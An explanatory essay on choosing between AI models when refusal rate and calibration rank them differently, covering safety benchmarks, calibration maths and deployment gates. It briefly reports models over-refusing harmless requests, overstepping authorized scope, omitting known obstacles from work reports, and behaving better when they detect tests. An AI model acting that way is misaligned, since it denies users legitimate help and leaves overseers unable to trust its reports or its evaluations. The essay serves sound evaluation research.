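# Choosing between AI models when refusal rate and calibration rank them differently

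## What refusal rate and calibration measure, and how they rank models differently

Evaluators use refusal rate and calibration to compare the safety of large language models. Refusal rate is the share of harmful requests, such as requests for help making a chemical weapon, that a model declines. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model is 70% confident in each of a hundred answers, about seventy are correct. A model that scores better than another on one measure does not always score better on the other.

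A low refusal rate matters when a user means harm, whereas poor calibration matters when a well-meaning user believes a wrong answer because nothing about it looked doubtful. In *Safetywashing*, a study of how closely safety benchmarks track general ability, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) observe that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents but could do more harm if used maliciously. That alone is a reason not to expect a single ranking of models by "safety".

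### How evaluators measure refusal

A model's refusal rate is the fraction of harmful requests it declines. To measure it, testers send the model a list of harmful prompts. HarmBench, for example, has 400, on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation, and chemical and biological harm. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* entry covers 81 models and 32,400 replies, which is too many for people to read, so a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) labels each reply safe or unsafe.

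Some judges examine replies much more closely than others. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* entry describes a version of the OR-Bench test that uses a classifier to search for typical refusal phrases. *Fortress*, from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, uses a much more detailed method to test safeguards against weapons, terrorism and serious crime. Experts wrote its adversarial prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's safeguards. For each prompt, they also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the reply contains usable help. Three language models answer each question, and the majority answer counts. If the majority answers "yes" to two of five questions, the reply gets a harm score of 40. The model's overall score is the average across all prompts, so lower is safer.

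A low refusal rate therefore doesn't always mean a high harm score, because a vague or useless reply is not a refusal but may contain nothing harmful. A model's harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests to which it gives harmful content. Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% gives only an upper limit for this rate.

A model that declined every request would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful prompts. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces the benchmarking firm's safety index based on refusals, gives this as its reason for testing harmless requests too. The share of harmless requests that a model wrongly declines is its over-refusal rate. Harmless prompts are useful for this test when they resemble harmful ones. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* entry, XSTest has 450 prompts, some that only sound dangerous and some similar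 ones that are unsafe. Scale AI pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic. For example, a request for a plan to repeat a crime might be paired with a request for the history of that crime.

Results for 26 older models on Scale AI's test show why both numbers are necessary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest harm score, 13.0, but it also declined 21% of the harmless prompts, more than any other model. DeepSeek R1 declined only 0.5% of the harmless prompts but had the highest harm score, 74.4. OpenAI's o3 had a harm score of 16.0, close to Claude's, with an over-refusal rate of 7.4%, about a third of Claude's. The models therefore differed in more than caution. o3 was better at refusal discrimination, the ability to separate requests a model should refuse from those it should answer.

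Some companies use a filter that blocks certain prompts before the model can reply. Scale AI gives a blocked harmful prompt a harm score of zero and does not count a blocked harmless prompt as a refusal. A filter that blocks too many prompts can therefore lower a model's harm score without raising its over-refusal score.

Refusal is easy to confuse with abstention. A model refuses when it declines because the request is harmful, and abstains when it declines because it does not know the answer. "I can't help with that" is a refusal if the question is how to culture anthrax, but an abstention if the question is who kept the lighthouse on a small island in 1911. Even a single organization may use "refusal" for both. Artificial Analysis counts refusals of harmful requests in its safety index, but its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, does not penalize a model for "refusing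 to answer", which there means admitting ignorance. A buyer who sees "refusal" in a table of results should check which meaning applies.

### How evaluators measure calibration

To measure calibration, an evaluator needs questions with known answers and a confidence for each answer the model gives. Evaluators usually get the confidence either by asking the model to give a percentage with its answer or by reading it from the model's internal probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it picks can serve as its confidence. This is harder to do with open questions, because the probability of a correct answer is split among its many possible wordings.

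The best-known published calibration scores come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, each model states its confidence in its answer, and another language model extracts the answer and compares it with the correct one.

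One answer cannot show whether a model is well calibrated. A wrong answer at 70% confidence is no evidence of a fault, because three in ten such answers ought to be wrong. So the evaluator sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and compares, within each group, the average confidence with the share that turned out right. Suppose there are n answers in all, and group k has nₖ answers, average confidence cₖ and accuracy aₖ. The calibration error is the typical gap between the two:

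calibration error = √[ Σₖ (nₖ / n) × (cₖ − aₖ)² ]

This is the root mean square version, the one Scale AI uses. Another common version averages the plain sizes of the gaps:

mean absolute calibration error = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |cₖ − aₖ|

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the root mean square figure is never smaller than the mean absolute one. Both are in percentage points, and zero means perfect calibration.

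When Humanity's Last Exam first appeared, the models that Scale AI tested got fewer than 10% of the questions right but were nearly always sure of their answers, which gave them calibration errors above 80 points. Scores have improved since, but models with similar accuracy can still differ widely in calibration. One model on the current leaderboard has an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20 points. Another, which Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, has an accuracy of 46.4% and a calibration error of 51 points.

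The word "calibration" can cause confusion here because many papers on over-refusal use "safety calibration" to mean refusal discrimination, which is how well a model refuses the right requests and answers the rest. This second meaning doesn't involve confidence figures, so a model can be excellent at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones and still state 95% confidence in every answer.

### The Brier score and its two parts

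Calibration error has an odd weakness, which the Brier score brings out. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability pᵢ and the outcome oᵢ, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 / n) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower score is better. A right answer at 95% confidence adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 to the sum. A wrong answer at the same confidence adds 0.95² = 0.9025, which is 361 times as much.

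The score mixes calibration with something else, and a little algebra separates them. Take a group of answers that all have the same stated confidence c, and let a be the share that is right. The right answers contribute (1 − c)² each and the wrong ones c² each, so the group's average is

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

Averaging over all the groups, each weighted by its size, gives

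Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ / n)(cₖ − aₖ)² + Σₖ (nₖ / n) aₖ(1 − aₖ)

The sum on the left is the calibration term. It is exactly the square of the root mean square calibration error. The sum on the right is the refinement term, and stated confidence has dropped out of it except as a way of sorting answers into groups. It is small when the groups are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, and largest when they are half and half. In other words, it measures whether the model's confidence sorts good answers from bad ones. (The split is exact when every answer in a group has the same confidence, and approximate when a group covers a range.)

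A model that is right 80% of the time and gives 80% confidence for every answer has a calibration error of zero. But its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check, because it never varies. The refinement term reflects this flaw.

### Model A and Model B

Two hypothetical models with round figures illustrate the conflict. Each answers 100 factual questions and gets 80 right, and each wrongly declines 3% of harmless requests. They differ in how many harmful requests they refuse and in how they state their confidence.

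Model A refuses 97% of harmful requests and assigns 95% confidence to every answer. Model B refuses 88% of harmful requests. It assigns 95% confidence to 70 of its 100 answers and gets 65 of those right. It assigns 50% confidence to the other 30 and gets 15 right.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Over-refusal rate | 3% | 3% |
| Refusal rate | 97% | 88% |
| Calibration error | 15 points | about 1.8 points |
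| Unflagged errors per 100 answers | 20 | 5 |
| Brier score | 0.183 | 0.122 |
| Calibration term of the Brier score | 0.0225 | 0.0003 |
| Refinement term of the Brier score | 0.1600 | 0.1214 |

All of Model A's answers fall into one group, with 95% confidence and 80% accuracy, so its calibration error is the difference, 15 percentage points.

Model B has two groups. In the group at 95%, 65 of 70 answers are right, an accuracy of 92.9%, so the gap is about 2.1 points. In the group at 50%, 15 of 30 are right and the gap is zero. Squaring the 2.1-point gap gives about 4.6. The group holds 70% of the answers, which brings the weighted figure to about 3.2, and the square root of that is about 1.8 points. (The mean absolute version would be 1.5.)

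An unflagged error is a wrong answer given with high confidence, so the user has no prompt to check it. All 20 of Model A's errors are unflagged. Model B also makes 20 errors, but it gives only 5 of them at 95% confidence. It gives the other 15 at 50% confidence, which warns the user that they may be wrong. A user can catch those 15 errors by checking the 30 answers Model B gives at 50% confidence. Model A's confidence doesn't show which answers to check, so a user would have to check about 75 at random to catch 15 errors.

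Calibration explains only part of this advantage. Model B's Brier score is better by 0.061, of which 0.022 comes from calibration and 0.039 from refinement, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If Model A gave 80% confidence for every answer instead of 95%, its calibration error would vanish, but its user still wouldn't know which 20 answers were wrong. Most of the practical benefit of Model B therefore comes from refinement. People who argue for calibration often rely on both properties but name only calibration.

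Out of 1,000 harmful requests, Model A refuses all but 30 and Model B all but 120, so their refusal rates are 97% and 88%. If every request they fail to refuse yields harmful content, which is the simplest and harshest assumption, their harmful compliance rates are 3% and 12%. Model B then produces four times as many harmful replies as Model A, though its refusal rate is only nine percentage points lower.

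One model dominates another if it does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. A buyer can discard a dominated model without deciding which measures matter most. Here neither model dominates the other, so the buyer has to make that decision.

### Conflicts among current models

Refusal rate and calibration do sometimes rank real models differently, though the published evidence is patchy. Some evaluators measure both. The six tests in the Risk Index in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* include a set of virology questions for refusal and Humanity's Last Exam for miscalibration. For the newest models, the best available comparison is between Scale AI's harm scores and Artificial Analysis's hallucination rates. The hallucination rate is only a proxy for calibration. It is calculated by dividing wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including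 partial answers and abstentions.

| Model | Harm score, Scale AI (lower is safer) | Rank | Hallucination rate, Artificial Analysis (lower is better) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 13.4 ± 1.4 | 1 | 59% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 15.6 ± 1.9 | 2 | about 57% | 4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 16.0 ± 1.5 | 3 | 55% | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 16.4 ± 2.0 | 4 | 4% | 1 (tied) |
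| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 19.5 ± 2.2 | 5 | 4% | 1 (tied) |

The order is nearly reversed. The figures for the OpenAI models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is calculated from two other published results. It got 79% of the questions right and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore got 12% wrong, which is about 57% of the 21% it did not get right. Because the published results are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%, so Claude's place relative to the two OpenAI models is uncertain.

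The differences in hallucination rate between Google's models and the others are very large, but the differences in harm score are mostly small. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are the only pair whose margins of error for harm score do not overlap. That makes them a solid example of a conflict, but the order of the three models between them could easily change with a new set of prompts. The two tests also ran some of the models at different effort settings. A separate measure of refusal similarly favors OpenAI over Google. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical misuse is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, which is related to the two Google models in the table.

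The larger doubt is whether hallucination rate can stand in for calibration, because it depends on whether a model abstains when it lacks the answer, not on the model's stated confidence. The two measures happen to agree for the invented pair. Model A never abstains, so all 20 of its incorrect responses are wrong answers and its hallucination rate is 100%. If Model B withheld its 30 answers at 50% confidence, it would have 5 wrong answers among 35 responses that were not correct, a rate of 14%. But the model that says "80%" after every answer, and is right 80% of the time, would have perfect calibration and a hallucination rate of 100%. The rate also doesn't measure how much a model knows. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score of any model on the same test, despite its 57% hallucination rate, because it answers so many questions correctly.

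True calibration errors are available for a few older models that also have harm scores, and for these models the two measures barely conflict. Meta's Muse Spark has a harm score of 20.2 and a calibration error of 50 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Claude Opus 4.6 has a slightly worse harm score, 20.5, and a better calibration error, 46, according to an earlier version of the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The measures rank these two models in opposite order, but the 0.3 difference in harm score is far inside a margin of nearly 3. Llama 4 Maverick, an older Meta model, is worse than both on both measures, with a harm score of 40.1 and a calibration error of 83. So the two rankings can agree, and a buyer may find that one candidate is worse on both measures, which leaves no conflict to resolve.

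If the disagreement persists, the buyer needs a rule for choosing, and four deserve consideration. The first treats refusal of dangerous requests as a minimum safety standard that a model must meet before its other qualities are compared. The second puts calibration first, on the view that people can guard against a model's mistakes only if they can tell from its confidence where those mistakes are likely to be. The third combines the two measures into a weighted score and picks the model with the best total. The fourth gives up on a general ranking and estimates, for each deployment, how often each kind of error would happen and how serious it would be.

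## The case for making refusal of dangerous requests a condition of deployment

One way to choose between Model A and Model B is to rule out either one if it hasn't been shown to refuse dangerous requests reliably, and to compare their calibration only if both remain.

### Why refusal would come first

The main argument for requiring refusal is that dangerous replies can hurt people who never chose to use the model. A user who relies on a wrong answer did choose to use it, and can check the answer, ask someone else or stop using the model. The victim of an attack planned with the model's help may never have heard of it. Better calibration helps users but not that victim, so a buyer who accepts more dangerous replies in exchange for better calibration puts outsiders at greater risk to benefit users.

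Holders of this view add that some harms, such as an epidemic, can't be undone the way a mistake on a tax form usually can. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling AI capabilities that could do great damage, lists five conditions that a danger must meet before the company tracks it most closely. One is that the harm is immediate or beyond remedy. Another is that people could not already have caused it with older tools. The harm must also be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

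In practice, a refusal requirement set in advance is also harder to argue with than a judgment that weighs a model's good points against its bad ones. A company with a finished model has a strong incentive to release it, and someone can usually find enough good points to justify doing so.

Wrong answers also hurt people who never chose the model, such as a patient whose doctor trusted a confident but mistaken dose, so the point about consent is weaker than it first looks. Harm from dangerous requests differs mostly in scale and permanence, since a biological attack could harm thousands of people rather than one patient. The argument for requiring refusal is therefore strong for a small class of requests and weaker for milder ones. Many tests of refusal cover both kinds. HarmBench, for instance, includes misinformation alongside chemical and biological harm, though the harm from a misleading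 post can usually be undone.

### How a gate differs from a large weight

The rule has two steps. Let R be a model's refusal rate, E its calibration error and t the gate.

1. Discard every model for which R is below t.
2. From the models that remain, choose the one with the lowest E. If none remains, deploy none.

This may look like a weighted score that puts nearly all its weight on refusal, but the two rules can give different answers. Suppose a buyer scores each model, with both measures in percentage points, as

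score = 0.9 × R − 0.1 × E

One point of refusal rate then counts as much as nine points of calibration error. A model that refuses 94% of harmful requests will score higher than one that refuses 95% if its calibration error is more than nine points lower. If deployment requires a refusal rate of at least 95%, the first model is excluded, however good its calibration.

A heavier weight on refusal makes that trade rarer, but it can produce a ranking few people would want when both models refuse nearly all harmful requests. With a weight of 0.99 on refusal and 0.01 on calibration error, a model that refuses 99.5% of harmful requests and has a calibration error of 40 points beats a model that refuses 99% and is perfectly calibrated. Under a gate at 95%, both models pass and the perfectly calibrated one wins, because a refusal rate above 95% gives no further advantage.

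The rules also differ when every candidate is unsafe. A weighted score still selects one, while a gate can leave the buyer with nothing to deploy. People who favor gates consider this a major reason to use them.

The drawback of a fixed threshold is that a tiny difference can rule a model out. On a test with 1,000 harmful requests, a model that refuses 950 passes a 95% threshold and a model that refuses 949 fails, though nobody could tell the two apart in use.

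### Model A and Model B at different gates

Model A refuses more harmful requests and Model B is better calibrated, so the buyer's choice under this rule depends entirely on the gate.

| Minimum refusal rate | Model A (97%) | Model B (88%) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | fails | fails | neither |
| 95% | passes | fails | Model A |
| 85% | passes | passes | Model B |

If the gate is above 88% and no higher than 97%, only Model A passes. The buyer gets its 20 unflagged errors in every 100 answers, and the fact that Model B would have made only 5 plays no part in the decision. If the gate is at 88% or below, both models pass and the buyer chooses on calibration. That selects Model B, even though it fails to refuse four times as many harmful requests as Model A.

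The choice among real models depends just as much on where the limit is set. Of the five current models compared earlier, only GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 13.4, would meet a limit of 15 on Scale AI's harm score. All five would meet a limit of 20, and the two Gemini 4 models would then rank highest because of their much lower hallucination rates.

The argument for a gate shows at most that there should be a minimum refusal rate, not what that rate should be. Defending 95% over 85% requires estimating how much harm would result from failing to refuse another hundred of every thousand dangerous requests. The gate was supposed to make this kind of reasoning about expected harm unnecessary. A defender can reply that the estimate is made only once, in advance, away from the pressure of a launch. That is a real advantage, but the chosen minimum still needs a justification.

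### What can block a release in practice

Leading developers use deployment gates, though OpenAI's, the best documented here, is not a simple minimum refusal rate. OpenAI tracks three areas under its *Preparedness Framework*: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, it defines a "High" capability level, which would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and a "Critical" level, which would introduce a new kind of risk.

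OpenAI first tests what the model can do, using a version that almost never refuses so that refusals do not hide a dangerous ability. If the model reaches the High level, staff write a report on the planned safeguards, and an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The group then makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI cannot release a model at the High level until the safeguards are good enough. At the Critical level, the company also requires safeguards during development.

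Refusal is one of several safeguards. OpenAI can argue that malicious users will fail because the model refuses them and resists jailbreaks, prompts written to get past its safeguards. It can also argue that monitoring will catch such users in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. A model with a mediocre refusal rate could therefore qualify for deployment if other protections made up for it. A model too weak to help with a severe attack would not need any of these safeguards, including refusal.

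OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers legal duties in California and the European Union. It adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the list of dangers and sets a much lower bar for severity, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further protections. OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as still the foundation of its approach when it published this one in May.

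Neither document requires a model to meet a minimum standard of calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy, before release. OpenAI does look at related problems, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model it released in September, has a chapter on hallucinations.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety policies of the same general type. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, identifies a shared commitment to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before the right protections are in place. METR also notes that the policies differ in approach, so OpenAI's procedure is not a reliable guide to the details of the others. The shared commitments METR describes concern dangerous capabilities and protections against them, not whether a model's confidence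 is accurate. Outside the companies, the safety research organization FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard for safeguards.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows how a gate differs from an average, because improvement in one area did not make up for shortfalls in others. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September. According to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the model had improved in some ways, including on "laziness". But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope or for how it told users about the work it had done.

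Both of the failings Jain named, though, belong to alignment testing, which examines whether a model does what its users and developers intend, so neither refusal nor calibration decided the case. The case supports setting conditions for deployment, but it doesn't show that refusal should be one of them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, rates the company's next two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capability. OpenAI released them with what it calls its strongest safeguards yet. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks. OpenAI responded to this poor refusal result by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse, and it still released them.

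On most alignment tests in the same card, the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That sounds close to one of the faults that had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, though it may well have been smaller this time. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for the threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether it held the new models to the same standard as GPT-6.1 Astra.

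Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could pass the tests required for deployment and then behave worse in use. Mowshowitz therefore takes a score that only matches the previous model's as a sign that the newer model is worse.

OpenAI's limit has also been tested as its models have improved. Its 2025 framework called for halting development of any model with Critical capabilities until the company had specified safeguards to match. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework as GPT-6 Astra neared the Critical level for cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It released the model in September. The 2025 text had said that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level,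 though a skeptic could still object that the company changed its rules just as a product neared the limit. For the release, OpenAI added protections by training the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and limiting access to its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes an alignment evaluation that could block the model even from use inside the company.

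Critics have better grounds for objecting to two features of the 2025 text. The first is that OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say so publicly, overall risk must not rise meaningfully, and OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival. There is some logic to this, since refusing a request prevents less harm when the same help is available elsewhere, but it also makes OpenAI's requirements depend partly on its least careful competitor. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, also objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The standard is "sufficiently" low risk, which leaves most of the decision to whoever interprets the word.

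### The objection that refusal rate is the wrong gate

A model can have a higher refusal rate simply because it refuses more requests of every kind, dangerous or not. A buyer without a Safety Advisory Group will still be tempted to use this rate because it is the easiest number to find.

Refusal discrimination needs a measure that takes both harmful and harmless requests into account. Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, is a simple one. In medicine it is the share of sick people a test correctly identifies, plus the share of healthy people it correctly clears, minus one. For a language model this becomes

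J = share of harmful requests refused + share of harmless requests answered − 1

which is the same as the refusal rate minus the over-refusal rate. Model A refuses 97% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, so its J is 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94. For Model B it is 0.88 − 0.03 = 0.85. A perfect model scores 1. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does a model that refuses nothing.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used J to compare 19 models on biology research in May 2026. The researchers wrote 141 prompts in 47 sets of three, where each set asks for the same kind of protein-design work on three different proteins. A set might cover an ordinary human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and a bacterial toxin under strict US controls. The researchers call these tiers benign, borderline and dual-use, the last meaning that the knowledge could serve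 both research and harm. Because the task stays the same within each set, a difference in refusals should reflect how the model assesses the protein's risk. Each model answered every prompt five times, and three other language models classified the replies.

The models' overall refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6% on identical prompts, and neither extreme is good. Each tier holds a third of the prompts, so the model that refused 94.6% overall must have refused at least 84% of the benign ones, even if it answered only benign prompts. Its J therefore cannot exceed about 0.16. The model at the other end refused almost nothing, so its J must be close to zero.

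xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. That score means it refused at least 78.7% of the prompts it should have refused and at most 21.3% of those it should have answered. A gate based on overall refusal rate would have favored six models that were worse at distinguishing between the two kinds of prompt.

Results for Anthropic's Claude Opus line show how misleading a single number could be over time. Weidener and colleagues tested versions 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 and found that J was 65% lower for 4.7 than for its predecessors. The newer model discriminated less well between prompts and was no better at catching the dual-use ones. Nearly all of Anthropic's strict refusals (99.8%) carried the same reason code. The researchers take this as a sign that the refusals come from the company's service as a whole, perhaps from a filter outside the model, rather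 than from the model's judgment of each prompt.

A yes-or-no count of refusals also misses partial help. Half of the 18 models that the researchers class as frontier models sometimes hedged on dual-use prompts and then helped anyway. Refusal rates can also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. When the researchers varied these instructions on a subset of 36 prompts, refusal rates moved by at most 6.7 percentage points for the Anthropic models but by 27 to 87 points for the other models in this check. One of those other models could meet a refusal requirement under one system prompt and fail it under another.

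RefusalBench has a weakness that matters for using J as a condition of deployment. Its tiers follow the official classification of the organism or protein, regardless of the request's purpose. J therefore rewards a model for refusing to design a molecule that binds to a toxin, even though such a molecule could be the first step toward an antidote. Many biologists would call that refusal a mistake. The benchmark also has a separate set of 15 prompts that any model ought to refuse, and three models failed that check. These prompts are better evidence of danger than the dual-use tier, but there are very few of them.

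A second study looked at both kinds of error in models whose weights anyone can download. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 of these on four sets of prompts and collected more than 7.1 million replies. Two language models judged whether each reply was a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one. Across the 21 models, over-refusal and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated, with r = −0.032. (A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean that one rate could be predicted exactly from the other, and 0 means no linear relationship.)

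The table gives results for four of the models on the OR-Bench prompts. The last column, calculated here from the other two, is a version of J that counts any safe reply to a harmful prompt as a success, even if it is not a refusal.

| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate | J, counting all safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 0.99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 0.89 |
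| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 0.70 |
| Airavata | 40.70% | 11.70% | 0.48 |

Airavata, a model developed for India, is the clearest example of how a model can be cautious in general without being safe. It declined two in five harmless prompts and still gave harmful content in response to more than one in ten harmful ones. Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B look more like the familiar trade-off, with one too strict and the other too lax. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, so a model can be held to a strict standard on harmful replies and still be useful for ordinary work.

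A buyer shouldn't infer from a model's general cautiousness that it will refuse the requests that matter. Al Hasan and Biswas go further and conclude that a model's refusal rate is almost no guide to how vulnerable it is to harmful prompts, but their correlation doesn't quite support that. It concerns refusals of harmless prompts, whereas a gate would normally concern refusals of harmful ones. Those are tied to harmful compliance by definition, because a model hasn't helped with a request it refuses. The sample is also only 21 models, so the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between roughly −0.46 and 0.41.

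### A narrower gate

Defenders can accept most of this and change what they measure. Instead of the raw refusal rate, they would test how well a model distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones, and they would make passing a condition of deployment only for severe harms. A model would have to refuse requests for serious help with a weapon while answering ordinary questions in the same field. Evaluators would consider lesser harms, such as insults and piracy, along with calibration when they compare the models that pass.

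Limiting the gate to severe harms is clearly an improvement, because an overall refusal rate can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 harmful requests put to Models A and B were about weapons. Model A failed to refuse 30 requests, and if all 30 were about weapons, it refused only 40% of the weapons requests. Model B failed to refuse 120, but if all of those were about minor harms, it refused all 50 weapons requests. Model B would then pass a gate on severe harms and Model A would fail, the reverse of the result at 95%. These figures are invented, but a real model's overall refusal rate wouldn't show which kinds of requests it failed to refuse either, so the buyer needs results for each type of harm.

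Using J as the gate is harder to defend. J gives the same weight to one percentage point of over-refusal as to one point of missed danger, which allows the trade-off that a gate is meant to rule out. In the table above, a gate at 0.6 would admit DeepSeek-R1-7B and exclude Airavata, even though DeepSeek's model gave harmful content two and a half times as often. The argument for a gate treats a needless refusal as an annoyance that a user can work around, so having fewer of them shouldn't make up for helping with an attack. It makes more sense to gate on harmful compliance for severe requests and leave over-refusal to the second step. That step must count over-refusal, because if calibration alone decided among the models that passed, a model that refused nearly every request could still win.

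A model can get better at handling unsafe requests without needlessly refusing more often. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor both at handling unsafe requests safely and at avoiding needless refusals. OpenAI also trained the model to apply a stricter boundary to users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. The model's refusal rate therefore depends on the user, so a deployment condition based on that rate would have to specify which users it covers.

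The narrower condition still leaves open what refusal rate to require, and severe harms make that rate harder to choose. A small chance of success on one request can add up to a large one for someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, as with Model A under the harshest assumption, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 23 attempts. With Model B, at 12%, reaching about the same chance would take 6 attempts. These figures are only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and a company can block a user who keeps asking. But they suggest that refusal rates of 95% and 85% may both be far too low for the worst requests.

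A stricter level is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a model gives harmful help in fewer than one in a thousand severe cases, a tester would need about 3,000 suitable prompts without a single failure. A perfect result on only 15 prompts would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 18%. The scoring is also in doubt, because Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two judges largely agreed about over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful compliance, which the gate would rely on.

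Another question is why only refusal should have a gate. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its own work to users, a fault that can cause harm without a malicious user. Misleading reports of finished work and overconfident answers do similar harm, since both give people a reason to skip checks they should make. Defenders of a refusal-only gate can reply that such mistakes are usually reversible. That is less convincing when a model acts on its own for hours, because a mistake may become permanent before anyone notices it.

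## The case for putting calibration first

A buyer who puts calibration first picks the model whose confidence best matches how often it is right, and considers refusals only if the leading candidates are about equally well calibrated. Of the two invented models, this buyer would pick Model B, which has a calibration error of about 1.8 points, compared with 15 for Model A.

### Why calibration would come first

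Most people who use a language model mean no harm, so the harm they are most likely to encounter is a wrong answer that looks certain. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and the rest are factual questions like those in the invented test. Out of a million requests, Model A would give harmful content at most 30 times and Model B at most 120 times. Model A would also make about 200,000 unflagged errors, and Model B about 50,000. Choosing Model A therefore avoids up to 90 harmful replies but adds about 150,000 unflagged errors.

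The share of harmful requests here is a guess. Most of the extra errors would be trivial, while one of the 90 replies might be serious, so the counts aren't enough to choose between the models. But they show why someone who thinks mainly about ordinary use would find it odd to rank models by refusals.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are both right 90% of the time but differ much as Models A and B do. It cites research suggesting that people tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident and double-check right answers that sound hesitant.

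A model can be well calibrated in its internal probabilities and badly calibrated in the confidence it states, or the reverse. Users see only the stated confidence, so a buyer should ask which kind of calibration a published score measures.

Software depends on confidence too. An agent, meaning a model that carries out a task in many steps, needs some signal for when to go ahead and when to stop and ask. Suppose a task has ten steps, each as hard as one of the invented test questions, and that errors are independent. Model A flags nothing, so the chance that all ten steps are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With Model B, the software can pause at every step that gets 50% confidence, about three per task, and have a person correct any error. Unflagged errors remain in 5 of every 100 steps, so the chance of a fully correct result rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

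Some people who hold this view go further and argue that every other safeguard on ordinary answers also needs calibration. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about the usual fixes. A program that detects false statements has to estimate how likely each statement is to be false. A system that sends each question to a specialist model has to estimate which specialist is competent. On this view, adding such parts moves the calibration problem without solving it.

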